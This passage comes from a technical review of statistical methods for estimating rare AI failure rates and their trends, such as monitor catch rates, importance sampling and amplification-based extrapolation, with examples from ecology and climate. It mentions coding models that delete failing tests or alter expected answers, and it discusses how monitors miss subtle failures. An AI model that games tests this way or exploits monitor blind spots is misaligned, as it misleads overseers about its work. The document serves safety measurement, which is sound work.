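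The overall share s can also change while the monitor stays the same. Suppose the monitor catches half of all blatant failures and one in twenty subtle ones. At first the model produces 1 of each per 100,000 rollouts, and later it produces 1 blatant failure and 5 subtle ones. The true level triples from 2 to 6, but the flag rate rises only 36%, from 0.55 to 0.75. This is because the monitor now catches 12.5% of failures instead of 27.5%.

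Ecologists have long argued about how often it is safe to assume constant detection. *The risks of learning* discusses wildlife counts in which a change in detection is confused with a change in the population. *Spatial Variation in Abundance Parameters of a Federally Threatened Groundwater Salamander* compares raw counts because too few animals were recaptured to estimate detection. It acknowledges that amphibian counts commonly violate the assumption, but argues that any trend in detection was probably small next to the trend in the number of animals. That argument is reasonable only if the trend in the counts is large.

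*Simulation-based assessment of the performance of hierarchical abundance estimators* tested the general claim on simulated camera-trap surveys. Its three statistical models estimated a 10% or 20% decline accurately more often than they estimated abundance. But 48–66% of the estimated trends were misleading for a 10% decline, and 31–44% for a 20% decline, even though the simulations allowed a relative error of up to 50%. The simulations also left out year-to-year changes in the cameras' detection, which would make the results worse.

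### Keeping every failure but few successes

Sometimes the unknown factor comes from how a developer selects the data. Suppose a program finds 30 failures in a million rollouts of a model's old version and 90 in a million rollouts of the new one. The developer wants to know which features besides the version are associated with failure, such as task length or a deadline in the prompt, and someone has to read each transcript to record them. Nobody can read two million transcripts, so the developer keeps all 120 failures and a random 1 in 10,000 of the successes.

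| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Failures and successes in all rollouts | 30 and 999,970 | 90 and 999,910 |
| Failures and successes kept | 30 and 100 | 90 and 100 |
| Failure rate in the kept data | 23% | 47% |
| Odds of failure in the kept data | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The failure rates in the kept data are far too high, and their ratio is about 2, when the true ratio is 3. The ratio of the odds in the kept data is 3, which matches the true rate ratio because failures are rare.

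Logistic regression works with the logarithm of the odds, so the result extends to any number of features. Suppose the log odds of failure depend on a feature x:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + bx

The developer keeps a fraction f₁ of the failures and a fraction f₀ of the successes, regardless of x. Among the kept rollouts, the odds of failure are f₁p / (f₀(1 − p)), and their logarithm is

a + ln(f₁/f₀) + bx

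The slope b is unchanged, but the intercept a, which sets the level, has shifted, and the kept data contain no information about how far.

Medical researchers use this design in case-control studies, which compare people who have a disease with people who don't. Prentice and Pyke (1979), in *Logistic Disease Incidence Models and Case-Control Studies*, showed that researchers can analyze such data with ordinary logistic regression, as if they had followed a random group of people to see who fell ill. Breslow, Robins and Wellner (2000), in *On the semi-parametric efficiency of logistic regression under case-control sampling*, trace the idea to a symmetry in the odds ratio that Cornfield used in 1951. The ratio is the same whether a researcher compares the odds of disease among smokers and non-smokers or the odds of smoking among the sick and the healthy. They also prove that, without further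 assumptions, no method can estimate the slopes more precisely from the same data, and they confirm that such data can't identify the intercept.

King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, brought the method to the study of war. Each of their 303,814 observations was a pair of countries in a single year, and in 1,042 of them the pair was at war. Most of the peaceful pairs carry little information, because countries such as Burkina Faso and St. Lucia have hardly any dealings with each other. King and Zeng calculate that researchers can save up to 99% of the variable cost of gathering data if they collect all the pairs at war and a small random sample of the peaceful ones.

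To recover the level, they subtract a correction from the fitted intercept:

ln[((1 − τ)/τ) × (ȳ/(1 − ȳ))]

Here ȳ is the share of events in the sample and τ is their share in the population, which has to come from outside the sample. For wars, τ is 0.34%. In a sample with equal numbers of wars and peaceful pairs, the correction is 5.67, so without it the estimated odds of war would be about 290 times too high. For wars, τ is easy to find because historians have a complete list of them, but a developer who learns of failures from user complaints has no such list.

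Discarding most of the successes loses little precision. With all two million rollouts, the standard error of the log ratio between the two versions is √(1/30 + 1/90), or 0.21. With only 100 successes kept from each version, it is √(1/30 + 1/90 + 1/100 + 1/100), or 0.25. Keeping 300 from each gives 0.23. King and Zeng see little reason to collect more than about two to five times as many non-events as events. They suggest starting with equal numbers and adding non-events until the confidence intervals are narrow enough.

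The method requires that selection depend only on the outcome. King and Zeng warn against comparing liver cancer patients in a hospital with a random sample of healthy people, because the patients are also people who sought medical care and found the right specialist. An AI developer would make the same mistake by taking failures from professional programmers' complaints and successes from all users, since professional use would then appear to cause failures. The fractions of failures and successes kept must also stay the same over time. If the developer kept 1 in 10,000 successes from the old version and 1 in 5,000 from the new one, the odds of failure in the samples would be 0.3 and 0.45, and the tripling would look like a 50% increase.

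A developer who wants only the trend and knows how many rollouts each version produced can compare the counts directly, without this design. The design is useful when recording the features takes a lot of resources, or when only a sample of the successes, of unknown size, was kept.

### Trends in the most extreme observations

Counts and logistic regression treat failure as a matter of yes or no, but many measurements have degrees. A rain gauge records millimeters, and a monitor can give each rollout a suspicion score. A developer may care about scores so high that the record contains only a handful of them, or none. Einmahl, de Haan and Zhou, in *Statistics of heteroscedastic extremes*, introduced a model for trends in such observations. Let Fₜ(x) be the probability that an observation at time t is no larger than x, and F(x) the same probability for some fixed baseline. The model assumes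 that, as x rises toward the top of its range,

(1 − Fₜ(x)) / (1 − F(x)) → c(t)

The probability of exceeding any sufficiently high threshold at time t is c(t) times the baseline probability. Doubling c and halving the baseline would leave these probabilities unchanged, so *Heteroscedastic Extremes* (Einmahl, 2013) fixes the average of c over the whole record at 1. If c(t) is 2, extremes are twice as common at time t as on average over the record.

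To estimate c, a researcher takes the k largest observations and notes when each occurred. Let Ĉ(t) be the share of them that occurred by time t, with t running from 0 at the start of the record to 1 at its end. The slope of Ĉ at time t estimates c(t). If nothing has changed, the k largest should be spread evenly and Ĉ(t) should be close to t. If extremes are becoming more common, they cluster toward the end. The calculation does not involve the baseline F. The threshold is the largest observation outside the top k, so the researcher does not need to know how rare it is.

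The usual test multiplies the largest gap between Ĉ(t) and t by √k. With no trend and a reasonably large k, the result exceeds 1.36 only 5% of the time. This is a version of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Suppose a developer takes the 100 highest suspicion scores from a long training run and finds that only 35 came from the first half. The gap at the midpoint is 0.15, and multiplying by √100 gives 1.5, which is above 1.36, so the test detects a change.

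This test can be less powerful than one that assumes a particular shape for the trend, even when that shape is slightly wrong, according to *Trend detection for heteroscedastic extremes* (2020). It also assumes that the observations are independent. *Statistics for Heteroscedastic Time Series Extremes* (Bücher and Jennessen, 2022) extends it to records in which one extreme tends to follow another. *Censored Heteroscedastic Extremes* (2026) extends the model to data in which some values are only partly known.

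The main assumption is that the same c(t) applies at every high threshold, so mild and severe extremes become more common by the same factor. This allows a researcher to learn about the severe ones from the mild ones. The assumption fails if the shape of the tail changes. Suppose the probability of exceeding x is x⁻² at first and x⁻¹·⁵ later. The later probability is then 3.2 times the earlier one at a threshold of 10, but 32 times at 1,000. A developer who measured the trend at the lower threshold would miss most of the rise in the worst cases.

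de Haan, Klein Tank and Neves, in *On tail trend detection*, applied a simple form of the model to heavy rain. They assumed that c(t) = eᵇᵗ, with the start of the record as the baseline, so that a single number b describes the trend. Their data came from 18 gauges in Germany and the Netherlands from 1918 to 2007, divided into 18 blocks of five years. Because one storm can last more than a day, they first thinned each gauge's record: they selected the wettest day, removed the days before and after it, selected the wettest remaining day, and so on. The threshold was roughly the kth wettest day of the first block. If Nⱼ is the number of days above it in block j, and tⱼ is the time of that block, then their preferred estimate is

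b̂ = Σ ln(Nⱼ/k) / Σ tⱼ

with both sums running over the 17 later blocks. In their simulations, this was more accurate than two estimators that also require the shape of the tail.

| Gauge | Estimated b (standard error) | Change in frequency over the record | Change per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hohenpeissenberg | −0.40 (0.33) | × 0.7 | −5% |
| Berlin | −0.06 (0.42) | × 0.9 | −1% |
| Dresden | 0.26 (0.29) | × 1.3 | +3% |
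| Eelde | 1.16 (0.36) | × 3.2 | +15% |
| Roermond | 1.61 (0.43) | × 5.0 | +21% |

The estimated trend was positive at all twelve gauges with an oceanic climate, and at six of these it was more than twice its standard error. None of the six continental gauges had an estimate close to twice its standard error. De Haan, Klein Tank and Neves tentatively concluded that the trend depends on how near a gauge is to the sea, which fits other evidence that warmer seas bring heavier rain.

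This evidence has a weakness because the first block sets the threshold for all the others. Under their variance formula, 17/18 of the variance of b̂ comes from those first five years if there is no trend. An unusually dry period from 1918 to 1922 would make heavy rain appear to increase for the rest of the century. Neighboring gauges would have shared those dry years, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. Ĉ(t) avoids this problem because its threshold comes from the whole record.

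Their chi-squared tests for a trend are less convincing than the estimates. In simulations, the tests rejected the hypothesis of no trend too often when it was true, particularly for small k. This is probably because the terms of the test statistic all share the error in the first block, whereas the chi-squared distribution requires independent terms. The accepted manuscript also gives the 5% critical value with 17 degrees of freedom as 8.67, but the correct value is 27.6. Without any trend, a statistic with that distribution would exceed 8.67 about 95% of the time. The tests indicated a trend at Frankfurt, where the estimate of b was 0.22 with a standard error of 0.40. That finding deserves little weight unless the statistic also exceeded 27.6.

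Einmahl, Ferreira and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial dependence and space-time trend in extreme events*, later examined 49 gauges in northwest Germany from 1931 to 2014. They analysed summer and winter separately, using the 1,000 largest observations across all the gauges. Only three of the 98 tests gave a p-value of 5% or less, and none came near the 0.1% they required because they were testing so many gauges. They concluded that there seemed to be no trend over time. But 1,000 observations among 49 gauges is about 20 each, at which the standard error of the log change over the record is about √(12/20), or 0.77. A doubling is a log change of 0.69, so the test at a single gauge would probably have missed one.

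### Estimating the ratio from failures alone

Unlike rainfall, a language model lets anyone with access to its probabilities calculate exactly how likely it was to write a given text, by multiplying the probabilities of the text's successive pieces. This makes it possible to estimate a rate ratio from a collection of failures without knowing how many rollouts it took to find them.

Let H be the set of all outputs that count as failures, and let p₁(y) and p₂(y) be the probabilities that the earlier and later models produce output y. Each model's level is the sum of its probabilities over H:

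P₁ = Σ p₁(y) and P₂ = Σ p₂(y), for y in H

Multiplying and dividing each term of P₂ by p₁(y), and then dividing the whole sum by P₁, gives

P₂/P₁ = Σ [p₁(y)/P₁] × [p₂(y)/p₁(y)], for y in H

The first bracket is the probability that a failure of the earlier model is y. The sum is therefore an average over the earlier model's failures:

P₂/P₁ = average of p₂(y)/p₁(y) over failures y of the earlier model

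The developer takes a random sample of those failures, computes the ratio of the two models' probabilities for each one, and averages the ratios. The prompt distribution doesn't affect the ratios if it is the same for both models. The developer doesn't need to calculate the unknown P₁, because the sample already reflects it, with more likely failures appearing more often.

Suppose there are only two possible failures. Failure A goes from 2 to 8 per million and failure B stays at 1 per million, so the total goes from 3 to 9 per million, a ratio of 3. Among the earlier model's failures, two thirds are A, with a probability ratio of 4, and one third are B, with a ratio of 1. The average ratio over these failures is (2/3) × 4 + (1/3) × 1 = 3, the same as the ratio of the totals.

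The failure-only estimate can be more precise than one from counting. In this example, the individual ratios have a standard deviation of 1.4, so the average over 20 failures has a standard error of 0.32, or about 11%. Counting 20 failures before and 60 after would give the ratio a relative error of about 26%, and would require millions of rollouts of the later model, while the failure-only estimate requires none.

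If there is also a failure C that rises from 1 per billion to 20 per million, a ratio of 20,000, the true total goes from 3.001 to 29 per million, so the rate ratio is about 9.7. The formula is still correct, because C makes up 1 in 3,001 of the earlier model's failures and contributes 20,000/3,001, or about 6.7, to the average. But a sample of 100 failures has a 97% chance of containing no C, and its estimate will then be close to 3. If C appears once, the estimate jumps to about 200. The estimates average out to the right answer only over many samples, because most are too low and a few are far too high.

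The spread among the failures in such a sample doesn't reveal the problem, since A and B look the same whether or not C exists. The developer can partly protect against this by reversing the formula and averaging p₁(y)/p₂(y) over failures of the later model, which gives P₁/P₂. About 69% of the later model's failures are C, so even a small sample would include it, and the average of 0.103 corresponds to the correct ratio of 9.7. The reversed formula can instead miss kinds of failure that have almost disappeared. Large disagreement between the two directions suggests that the kinds of failure have changed. Using both requires failures from the later model, which may be hard to find early in a rise.

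Ratios for long rollouts can also differ enormously, so one or two of them may dominate the average. If the later model gives each piece of a 1,000-piece rollout a probability 1% higher, the ratio for the whole rollout is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. The method therefore works best for short outputs and for checkpoints that are close together.

For very small changes, the ratio becomes a slope. Suppose the model's probabilities depend smoothly on a quantity θ, such as its position on a path from one checkpoint to another. Differentiating P = Σ p(y) over the failures gives the sum of the derivatives dp(y)/dθ. Each of these equals p(y) × d ln p(y)/dθ, by the chain rule. Dividing by P turns the sum into an average again:

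d ln P/dθ = average of d ln p(y)/dθ over failures y

The slope of the failure rate on a logarithmic scale is the average score of the individual failures, where an output's score is the rate at which its log probability changes as the model changes. Reichherzer and colleagues call this the failure-conditioned score identity. They calculate a score by going through the text piece by piece and comparing how strongly the change in the model favors the piece the model wrote with how strongly it favors the alternatives on average. The identity lets them extrapolate from a model that fails often to one that rarely fails.

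The slope is even less sensitive to new failures than the ratio is. Suppose each failure's probability grows by a constant factor per step along the path from the earlier model to the later one. C then accounts for 0.4% of the slope of the log failure rate at the earlier model and 95% at the later one. A slope measured at the earlier model reflects almost only A and B, so it can't be used to predict when C will become the main contributor.

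Something similar happened when Reichherzer and colleagues used the ratio formula to estimate a fine-tuned model's failure rate from the outputs of a model that failed often. In one coding task, the sample contained none of the fine-tuned model's failing programs, and the estimate was about 75 times too low. In another, a rare failure appeared once, and the estimate was 11 times too high.

### What has to stay constant

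In all four cases, the measured rate is the true rate multiplied by an unknown factor u, and

ln(measured ratio) = ln(true ratio) + ln(u₂/u₁)

The last term is zero when u is the same at both times. For a monitor, u is the share of failures it catches. For outcome-based sampling, which uses odds instead of rates, u is f₁/f₀. For extremes, it is the baseline probability of exceeding the threshold. When the data contain only failures, u is the share of all failures that belong to the kinds in the sample. A sample of A and B covers 99.97% of the earlier model's failures but only 9 in 29 of the later model's. The share falls by a factor of 3.2, so a true ratio of 9.7 looks like 3.

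If u changes by a known amount, the developer can divide the change out. Knowing only a limit on the change also helps. Suppose tests of a monitor show that the share of failures it catches changed by no more than a factor of 1.5 in either direction. If the measured failure rate triples, then, ignoring chance error, the true rate has risen to between 2 and 4.5 times its earlier value. If the share caught could itself have tripled, the true rate may not have risen.

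## Estimating the level of failures too rare to count

Estimating a failure rate of 1 in 10 million by counting takes hundreds of millions of rollouts. Other methods need only a few hundred or a few thousand because they use information that counting ignores, such as how close each prompt came to causing a failure, or how likely the model was to write each failing output. Each method relies on an assumption to make up for the missing rollouts, and if that assumption is wrong, the estimate can be off by a factor of a hundred.

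### Extrapolating from the most dangerous prompts

A model may pass a single test on each of two prompts even if it fails on one once in 100 tries and on the other once in a billion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the probability of failure on a given prompt its elicitation probability, p. The failure rate over a set of prompts is the average of p. If the failure is one specific harmful sentence, a developer can compute p exactly from the model's probabilities, without seeing the model write it.

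In a test of 1,000 prompts, a handful will have much higher values of p than the rest, and a deployment with 100,000 prompts will probably contain some that are higher still. To forecast how high, Jones and colleagues turn each p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p, from −2.6 for a probability of one in a million to 0.37 for one half. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that ln S is often close to a straight line at the highest scores:

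ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

Here a is negative. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. The most dangerous of n prompts should score roughly Q(n), the score that only a share 1/n of prompts exceed. Setting S = 1/n and solving for the score gives

Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

(The paper prints ln n − b at this step, but the version here follows from the paper's previous line.) The formula p = exp(−exp(−Q)) then converts the score back into a probability.

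Suppose the fitted line says that 1% of prompts have a p above 1 in a million and 0.1% have a p above 1 in 10,000. ln p shrinks in magnitude by a third between those two points, from −13.8 to −9.2. A straight line implies that it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The most dangerous of 10,000 prompts should therefore have a p of about 0.2%, and the most dangerous of 100,000 about 1.7%.

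The same line gives an overall level of about 1.3 per million. About nine tenths of that comes from the most dangerous 0.1% of prompts, and a test of 1,000 prompts contains only one such prompt on average. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the line staying straight beyond the data.

Jones and colleagues tested the method by having a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 prompts and forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so the remaining forecasts must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. A bell curve fitted to all the scores did worse, with an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude.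 Its forecasts were also too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line.

They also forecast the chance of at least one failure in up to 500,000 queries. When that chance is small, it is nearly the level multiplied by the number of queries, so estimates of the two are off by about the same factor. Forecasts made from 1,000 prompts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 20.

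Most of these tests used the probability of one exact sentence, which ignores every other way of giving the same dangerous advice. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues instead sampled 100 to 500 answers per prompt and counted those that contained a key word. The average error fell to a factor of about 1.5. But probabilities much below 1% can't be measured with so few answers, and this limited how large the errors could be.

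These forecasts cover growth with the number of queries, not growth over time. In the example, the forecast for the worst prompt rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1.7% only because the deployment has a hundred times as many prompts; the model and the mix of prompts stay the same. To measure a trend, a developer has to repeat the whole procedure on a later model.

*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) found that the forecasts are usually too high, even when the true tail is exactly straight. This is partly because chance scatter in the ten highest scores makes the fitted line too flat, and a flatter line reaches any given rarity only at a higher score. When the deployment is 100 times larger than the test, the average forecast matches the correct forecast for a deployment 8 times larger than that. In the example, a true 1.7% would be forecast as about 6%. When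 the deployment is 1,000 times larger than the test, the factor of 8 rises to 17.

An overestimate is the safer mistake, but the forecast can be much too low if the test happens to contain none of a rare and dangerous kind of prompt. If such prompts make up a share ε of the total, the probability that a test of m prompts contains none while a deployment of N contains at least one is about

e^(−mε) × (1 − e^(−Nε))

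Suppose a dangerous kind of prompt makes up 1 in 10,000 prompts. A deployment of 100,000 prompts would include about 10 of them, but a test of 1,000 has a 90% chance of including none. If it includes none, the ten highest scores all come from ordinary prompts, and a line fitted to them gives no information about the dangerous kind.

Schwarzer and Niekum demonstrated this with a small language model instructed to keep a password secret. They mixed ordinary attempts to extract the password with a few prompts that an algorithm had optimized to succeed. In one illustrative case, the line predicted that the worst prompt had a 35% chance of extracting the password, but the true figure was 93%. They then trained the model to make its failures easier to forecast, which cut the squared error of the forecasts about 60-fold. With a larger model of 8 billion parameters, the error fell only 1.4-fold,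 partly because the forecasts were better to begin with.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling avoids extrapolation by using a second model, the proposal, that fails often. The developer samples k rollouts from the proposal, labels them, and gives each failure y a weight of p(y)/q(y), where p(y) is now the probability that the original model writes y and q(y) is the probability that the proposal does. With h(y) equal to 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimated level is

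P̂ = (1/k) Σ h(yᵢ) p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ)

The estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions is the true level. For a single rollout, that average is Σ q(y) × h(y) × p(y)/q(y), summed over all possible outputs. The q(y) cancels, leaving Σ p(y)h(y), the total probability of the original model's failures. The cancellation requires the proposal to have some chance, however small, of producing every failure that the original model can produce.

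Suppose a coding model deletes a failing test in 1 of every 100,000 rollouts, and the proposal does so in 30%. A batch of 1,000 rollouts from the proposal contains about 300 deletions. If each has a weight of 1/30,000, the weights add up to 0.01, and dividing by 1,000 gives the correct level of 1 in 100,000. The relative standard error is about 5%. Reaching that precision by counting deletions in the coding model's own rollouts would take about 43 million rollouts.

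But suppose deletions make up only a tenth of the failures, or 1 in a million rollouts. In the other nine tenths, the model changes the expected answers inside the tests, and these changes are no more common under the proposal than under the original. In 99% of batches of 1,000, no changed answers appear, and the estimate is about 1 in a million, ten times too low. In the remaining 1%, a changed answer appears with a weight of 1 and raises the estimate to about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times too high. Like the ratio estimated from failures alone in the previous section, the estimate is right only on average over many batches.

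The proposal has poor coverage because it rarely produces the failures that account for most of the original model's failure rate. The batch with the low estimate again shows no sign of error, because its 300 failures have equal weights and the usual confidence interval is narrow. EleutherAI's importance sampling estimates were also too low, which is the typical direction of error.

In theory, a perfect proposal would produce only failures, each in proportion to its probability under the original model. Every weight would then equal the level, so a single rollout would be enough. But building this proposal would require knowing all the original model's failures and their probabilities, which is more information than the level the developer wants to estimate.

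Much of the recent work on language models builds on *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024). Wu and Hilton drew random inputs for three very small models and estimated how often a model's top choice for the next token (a word or piece of a word) would be a particular rare one. They used 4.3 billion samples to establish the true probabilities, which lay between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. They then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model, usually too few for plain sampling to produce the rare token even once.

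Two of the four methods used importance sampling on the inputs. One made each input token more likely if it tended to favor the target. The other took a random walk through inputs, changing one token at a time, and worked better on the largest of the three models. The remaining two methods fitted a distribution to the model's internal activity and calculated how often it would favor the target. The better of these split the internal state for each input into two parts and combined every first part with every second part, treating the parts as independent. This turned 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones.

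Importance sampling gave the most accurate estimates, but it wrongly estimated zero when the search found no input that produced the target. Wu and Hilton adjusted all the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which gave the zeros a positive value. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* objects that a developer would not have those true probabilities. Wu and Hilton also describe a case in which importance sampling cannot work. If a model scrambles its input with a cryptographic hash function, nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output, but treating the outputs as random still gives an estimate of that output's probability.

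In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to whole answers from ordinary chat models. For each fixed prompt, they estimated how often the model would answer harmfully. To make a proposal model, they compared the original model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, found the direction associated with refusing, and partly removed it. They could also blend the proposal with the original model, or switch back to the original after the first few words, to keep the importance weights from varying too much. They chose the best combination using a pilot run on a tenth of the prompts.

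Angell and colleagues tested five models on 313 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always picked the most likely next word. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Importance sampling generally matched the rates from those 10,000 answers with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and about 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability near 1 in 10,000.

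The comparison can't show whether the method works for much rarer failures. With 10,000 direct samples, a harmful answer with a probability of 1 in 100,000 would usually not appear, and Angell and colleagues left out requests that produced no harmful answers. This matters for their most striking result, that harmless-looking changes of wording can change the risk enormously. They estimated that Phi-4 would answer one insulting request harmfully 5 times in a trillion, but a paraphrase of it 1.5 times in 1,000. Direct sampling supported the high estimates for paraphrases, but nobody could check the estimate of 5 in a trillion that way, and poor coverage could have made it far too low.

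Mistakes by the judge can also distort the estimate unusually badly. A normal, harmless answer is usually at least about as likely under the original model as under the proposal, so its weight is around 1 or higher. If the judge wrongly labels one such answer a failure in a batch of 1,000, the estimate rises by about 1 in 1,000, which is 100 times a true level of 1 in 100,000. Developers should therefore read the failures with the largest weights, since there are usually only a few.

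### Making the failure common and extrapolating back

Another approach, logit-path extrapolation, estimates a model's failure rate by mixing the model with a less safe variant that fails often. To generate each token, it takes a weighted average of the two models' log probabilities for every possible next token (up to a constant, these are the logits), rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1, and samples from it. The developer counts failures at several mixtures in which they are common, plots the logarithm of the failure rate against the share of the less safe variant, and extends a straight line to a share of zero, which is the original model.

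Suppose mixtures with 60%, 50% and 40% of the less safe variant fail in 10%, 3.2% and 1% of rollouts. Each ten-point drop in that variant's share divides the failure rate by about 3.2, so four more steps give an estimate of 1 in 10,000 for the original model, at 0%. This estimate assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate follows a straight line when plotted against the less safe variant's share. The method's developers observed a roughly straight line as long as the failure rate stayed below about half, but no theorem guarantees one.

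They tested the method on Qwen3 4B and a version of it that no longer refuses harmful requests. They took prompts on which the original model had never complied in 100 tries and tried to identify those on which it complied at least once in 100,000. The method did this as well as direct sampling while using up to 30 times fewer rollouts, and it did better than importance sampling. But ranking prompts by risk is easier than estimating the level of risk, because the ranking would be just as good if every estimate were a hundred times too low.

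In October 2026, Reichherzer and colleagues published ALE, a three-step method that needs only one batch of labeled rollouts. It uses two checkpoints, one from before some safety training and one from after.

1. **Amplify.** The safety training changed the log probability of each possible next token. ALE subtracts a multiple of that change, which takes the model back to the earlier checkpoint and then beyond it, until the failure is common.
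2. **Locate.** ALE samples about a hundred unlabeled rollouts at each of a dozen or more strengths of amplification and measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the earlier checkpoint. From this it works out where the log failure rate is probably still rising in a straight line, and selects the strongest amplification in that range.
3. **Estimate.** The developer labels 1,024 new rollouts at that strength. The share of failures gives the rate there, and the average score of the failures gives the slope, by the identity derived in the previous section.

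The estimate for the target model is then

P̂ = P̂* × e^(−Δs)

where P̂* is the failure rate in the amplified batch, s is the slope, and Δ is the distance back to the target. In the example of comparing secret strings, 124 of 1,024 amplified rollouts failed, or 12%, at a distance of 5.5 steps from the fine-tuned model. If the slope were 1.7, the estimate would be 0.12 × e^(−9.35), or about 1 in 100,000. Because the slope appears in the exponent, an error of 10% in it would change that answer by a factor of 2.5.

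Reichherzer and colleagues compared ALE with direct counts for 41 targets, each a particular model on a particular coding task. ALE's estimate was within a factor of three of the count for 37 of them. On the 32 targets that both methods could handle, ALE was typically off by a factor of 1.35, while a line fitted to four mixtures, using the same number of labels, was typically off by a factor of 2.1. Some of the disagreement must come from errors in the counts, since a handful were based on as few as five failures. The comparison also included only targets with at least five counted failures, so it doesn't test ALE on levels much below 1 in 100,000.

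The same batch also yields an importance-sampling estimate, with the amplified model as the proposal, so Reichherzer and colleagues could compare the two calculations on identical failures. They measured coverage as the share of failing programs in the direct count that also appeared among the amplified model's failures. The table shows eight of their twelve results for complete functions. Each estimate is divided by the direct count, so a value of 1 means the two are equal.

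| Task and training step | Direct count per 100,000 (failures) | Coverage | Extrapolation | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption, step 10 | 12 (21) | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| Data file, step 8 | 10 (5) | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| Data file, step 9 | 8 (8) | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| Login token, step 6 | 110 (23) | 61% | 1.26 | 4.56 |
| Encryption, step 7 | 390 (20) | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| Key size, step 8 | 9 (18) | 94% | 1.86 | 0.80 |
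| Input pattern, step 10 | 19 (29) | 97% | 1.88 | 1.08 |
| Key size, step 6 | 720 (37) | 100% | 1.21 | 0.94 |

Reweighting is the more accurate method when coverage is nearly complete. With no coverage, it produced the two large errors described in the previous section (the first two rows here), while extrapolation came within a third of the direct count both times. In the first row, the 95% interval for the reweighted estimate ran from 0.8% to 2% of the direct count, so a narrow interval doesn't show that the estimate is accurate. Developers also can't use coverage to tell when reweighting will be inaccurate, because measuring coverage requires the direct count that reweighting is supposed to replace.

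Extrapolation probably succeeded in the first row partly by luck. Reweighting estimates what share of the target's level comes from the kinds of failure in the batch, and it put that share at about 1%. A straight line through the same failures overstated their share a hundredfold, and the failures missing from the batch happened to make up the difference. Something similar happened with the data file task at step 8. Amplification mostly produced programs that load files unsafely, whereas all the failures in the direct count were programs that load files safely but don't handle a particular error, which the benchmark also marks as a failure.

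At the next training step of the same task, the extrapolated estimate was eight times too low. A developer using these estimates to track the model through training would have seen the failure rate drop ninefold between steps 8 and 9 by extrapolation, and more than 300-fold by reweighting. The direct counts for these two steps, compared earlier, give no evidence of any change. Although the task, the judge and the method were the same at both checkpoints, each estimate was off by a different factor, so the errors did not cancel.

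Whether extrapolation comes out too high or too low depends on how the log failure rate curves between the amplified model and the target. Reichherzer and colleagues show that its curvature at any point is the difference between two quantities:

curvature = variance of the failures' scores − average token variance within the failures

The first term is large when different kinds of failure respond differently to amplification. The kinds that grow fastest dominate the amplified batch, but other kinds dominate closer to the target, so the true rate falls more slowly than the line and the estimate is too low. The second term measures how much the change in log probability varies among the possible next tokens, summed over the output. When this term is the larger of the two, the true rate falls faster than the line and the estimate is too high. This happens when amplification is so strong that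 most rollouts fail and the rate can hardly rise further.

The estimates therefore depend heavily on the amplification strength. In one experiment, moving the labeled batch one step further from the target left only 6 of 35 estimates within a factor of three. On another coding task, the amplified model failed in 698 of 1,024 rollouts, and extrapolation would have overstated the two levels by factors of 11 and 71. ALE now gives no estimate when more than half of the batch fails, but Reichherzer and colleagues added that rule after seeing this case.

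Reweighting still works when amplification is somewhat stronger than the selected strength. At two steps beyond that strength, all 35 estimates were within a factor of three, but at three steps, one was 283 times too low. A single program had supplied 99% of that target's estimate at two steps, and the batch at three steps did not include it.

A large gap between the two estimates is a useful sign that at least one is wrong, which is why Reichherzer and colleagues recommend reweighting as a cross-check. Agreement is weaker evidence that the estimates are right. For the data file task at step 9, they were within a factor of three of each other, but both were far too low.

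### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Splitting methods divide the path to a rare failure into stages that are each fairly likely. If a failure requires six stages and one run in ten gets from each stage to the next, the level is 0.1⁶, or 1 in a million. Adaptive multilevel splitting starts with, say, 1,000 runs, keeps the 100 that came closest to failure, makes varied copies of them until there are 1,000 again, and repeats. The weighted ensemble method gives each run a weight, then copies the runs that make progress and merges those that don't, keeping the total weight the same. With 1,000 independent runs at each of the six stages, the relative error would be about 23%. Counting failures directly would take about 18 million rollouts to match that. In practice, the copies resemble one another, which makes the error larger. Both methods also require a measure of progress toward the failure.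 If the model can fail suddenly, without first scoring high on that measure, they will usually miss those failures and underestimate the level. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* applies splitting to a model's internal activity, using Wu and Hilton's task. Its copies follow a fitted approximation of that activity, so any error in the fit carries over to the estimate. Splitting was more accurate than the recombination method on two of the three models and about equal on the third. However, the recombination method did better when the scoring penalized underestimates heavily, because it tends to overestimate.

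### Comparing the methods

| Method | Access needed | Main assumption | Approximate cost | Typical direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tail extrapolation | Probabilities of specific outputs, or many samples per prompt | The highest scores follow a straight line, and the test contains every important kind of prompt | 100 to 1,000 prompts, with up to 500 answers each if the developer has to sample | Too high, but too low if a dangerous kind of prompt is missing |
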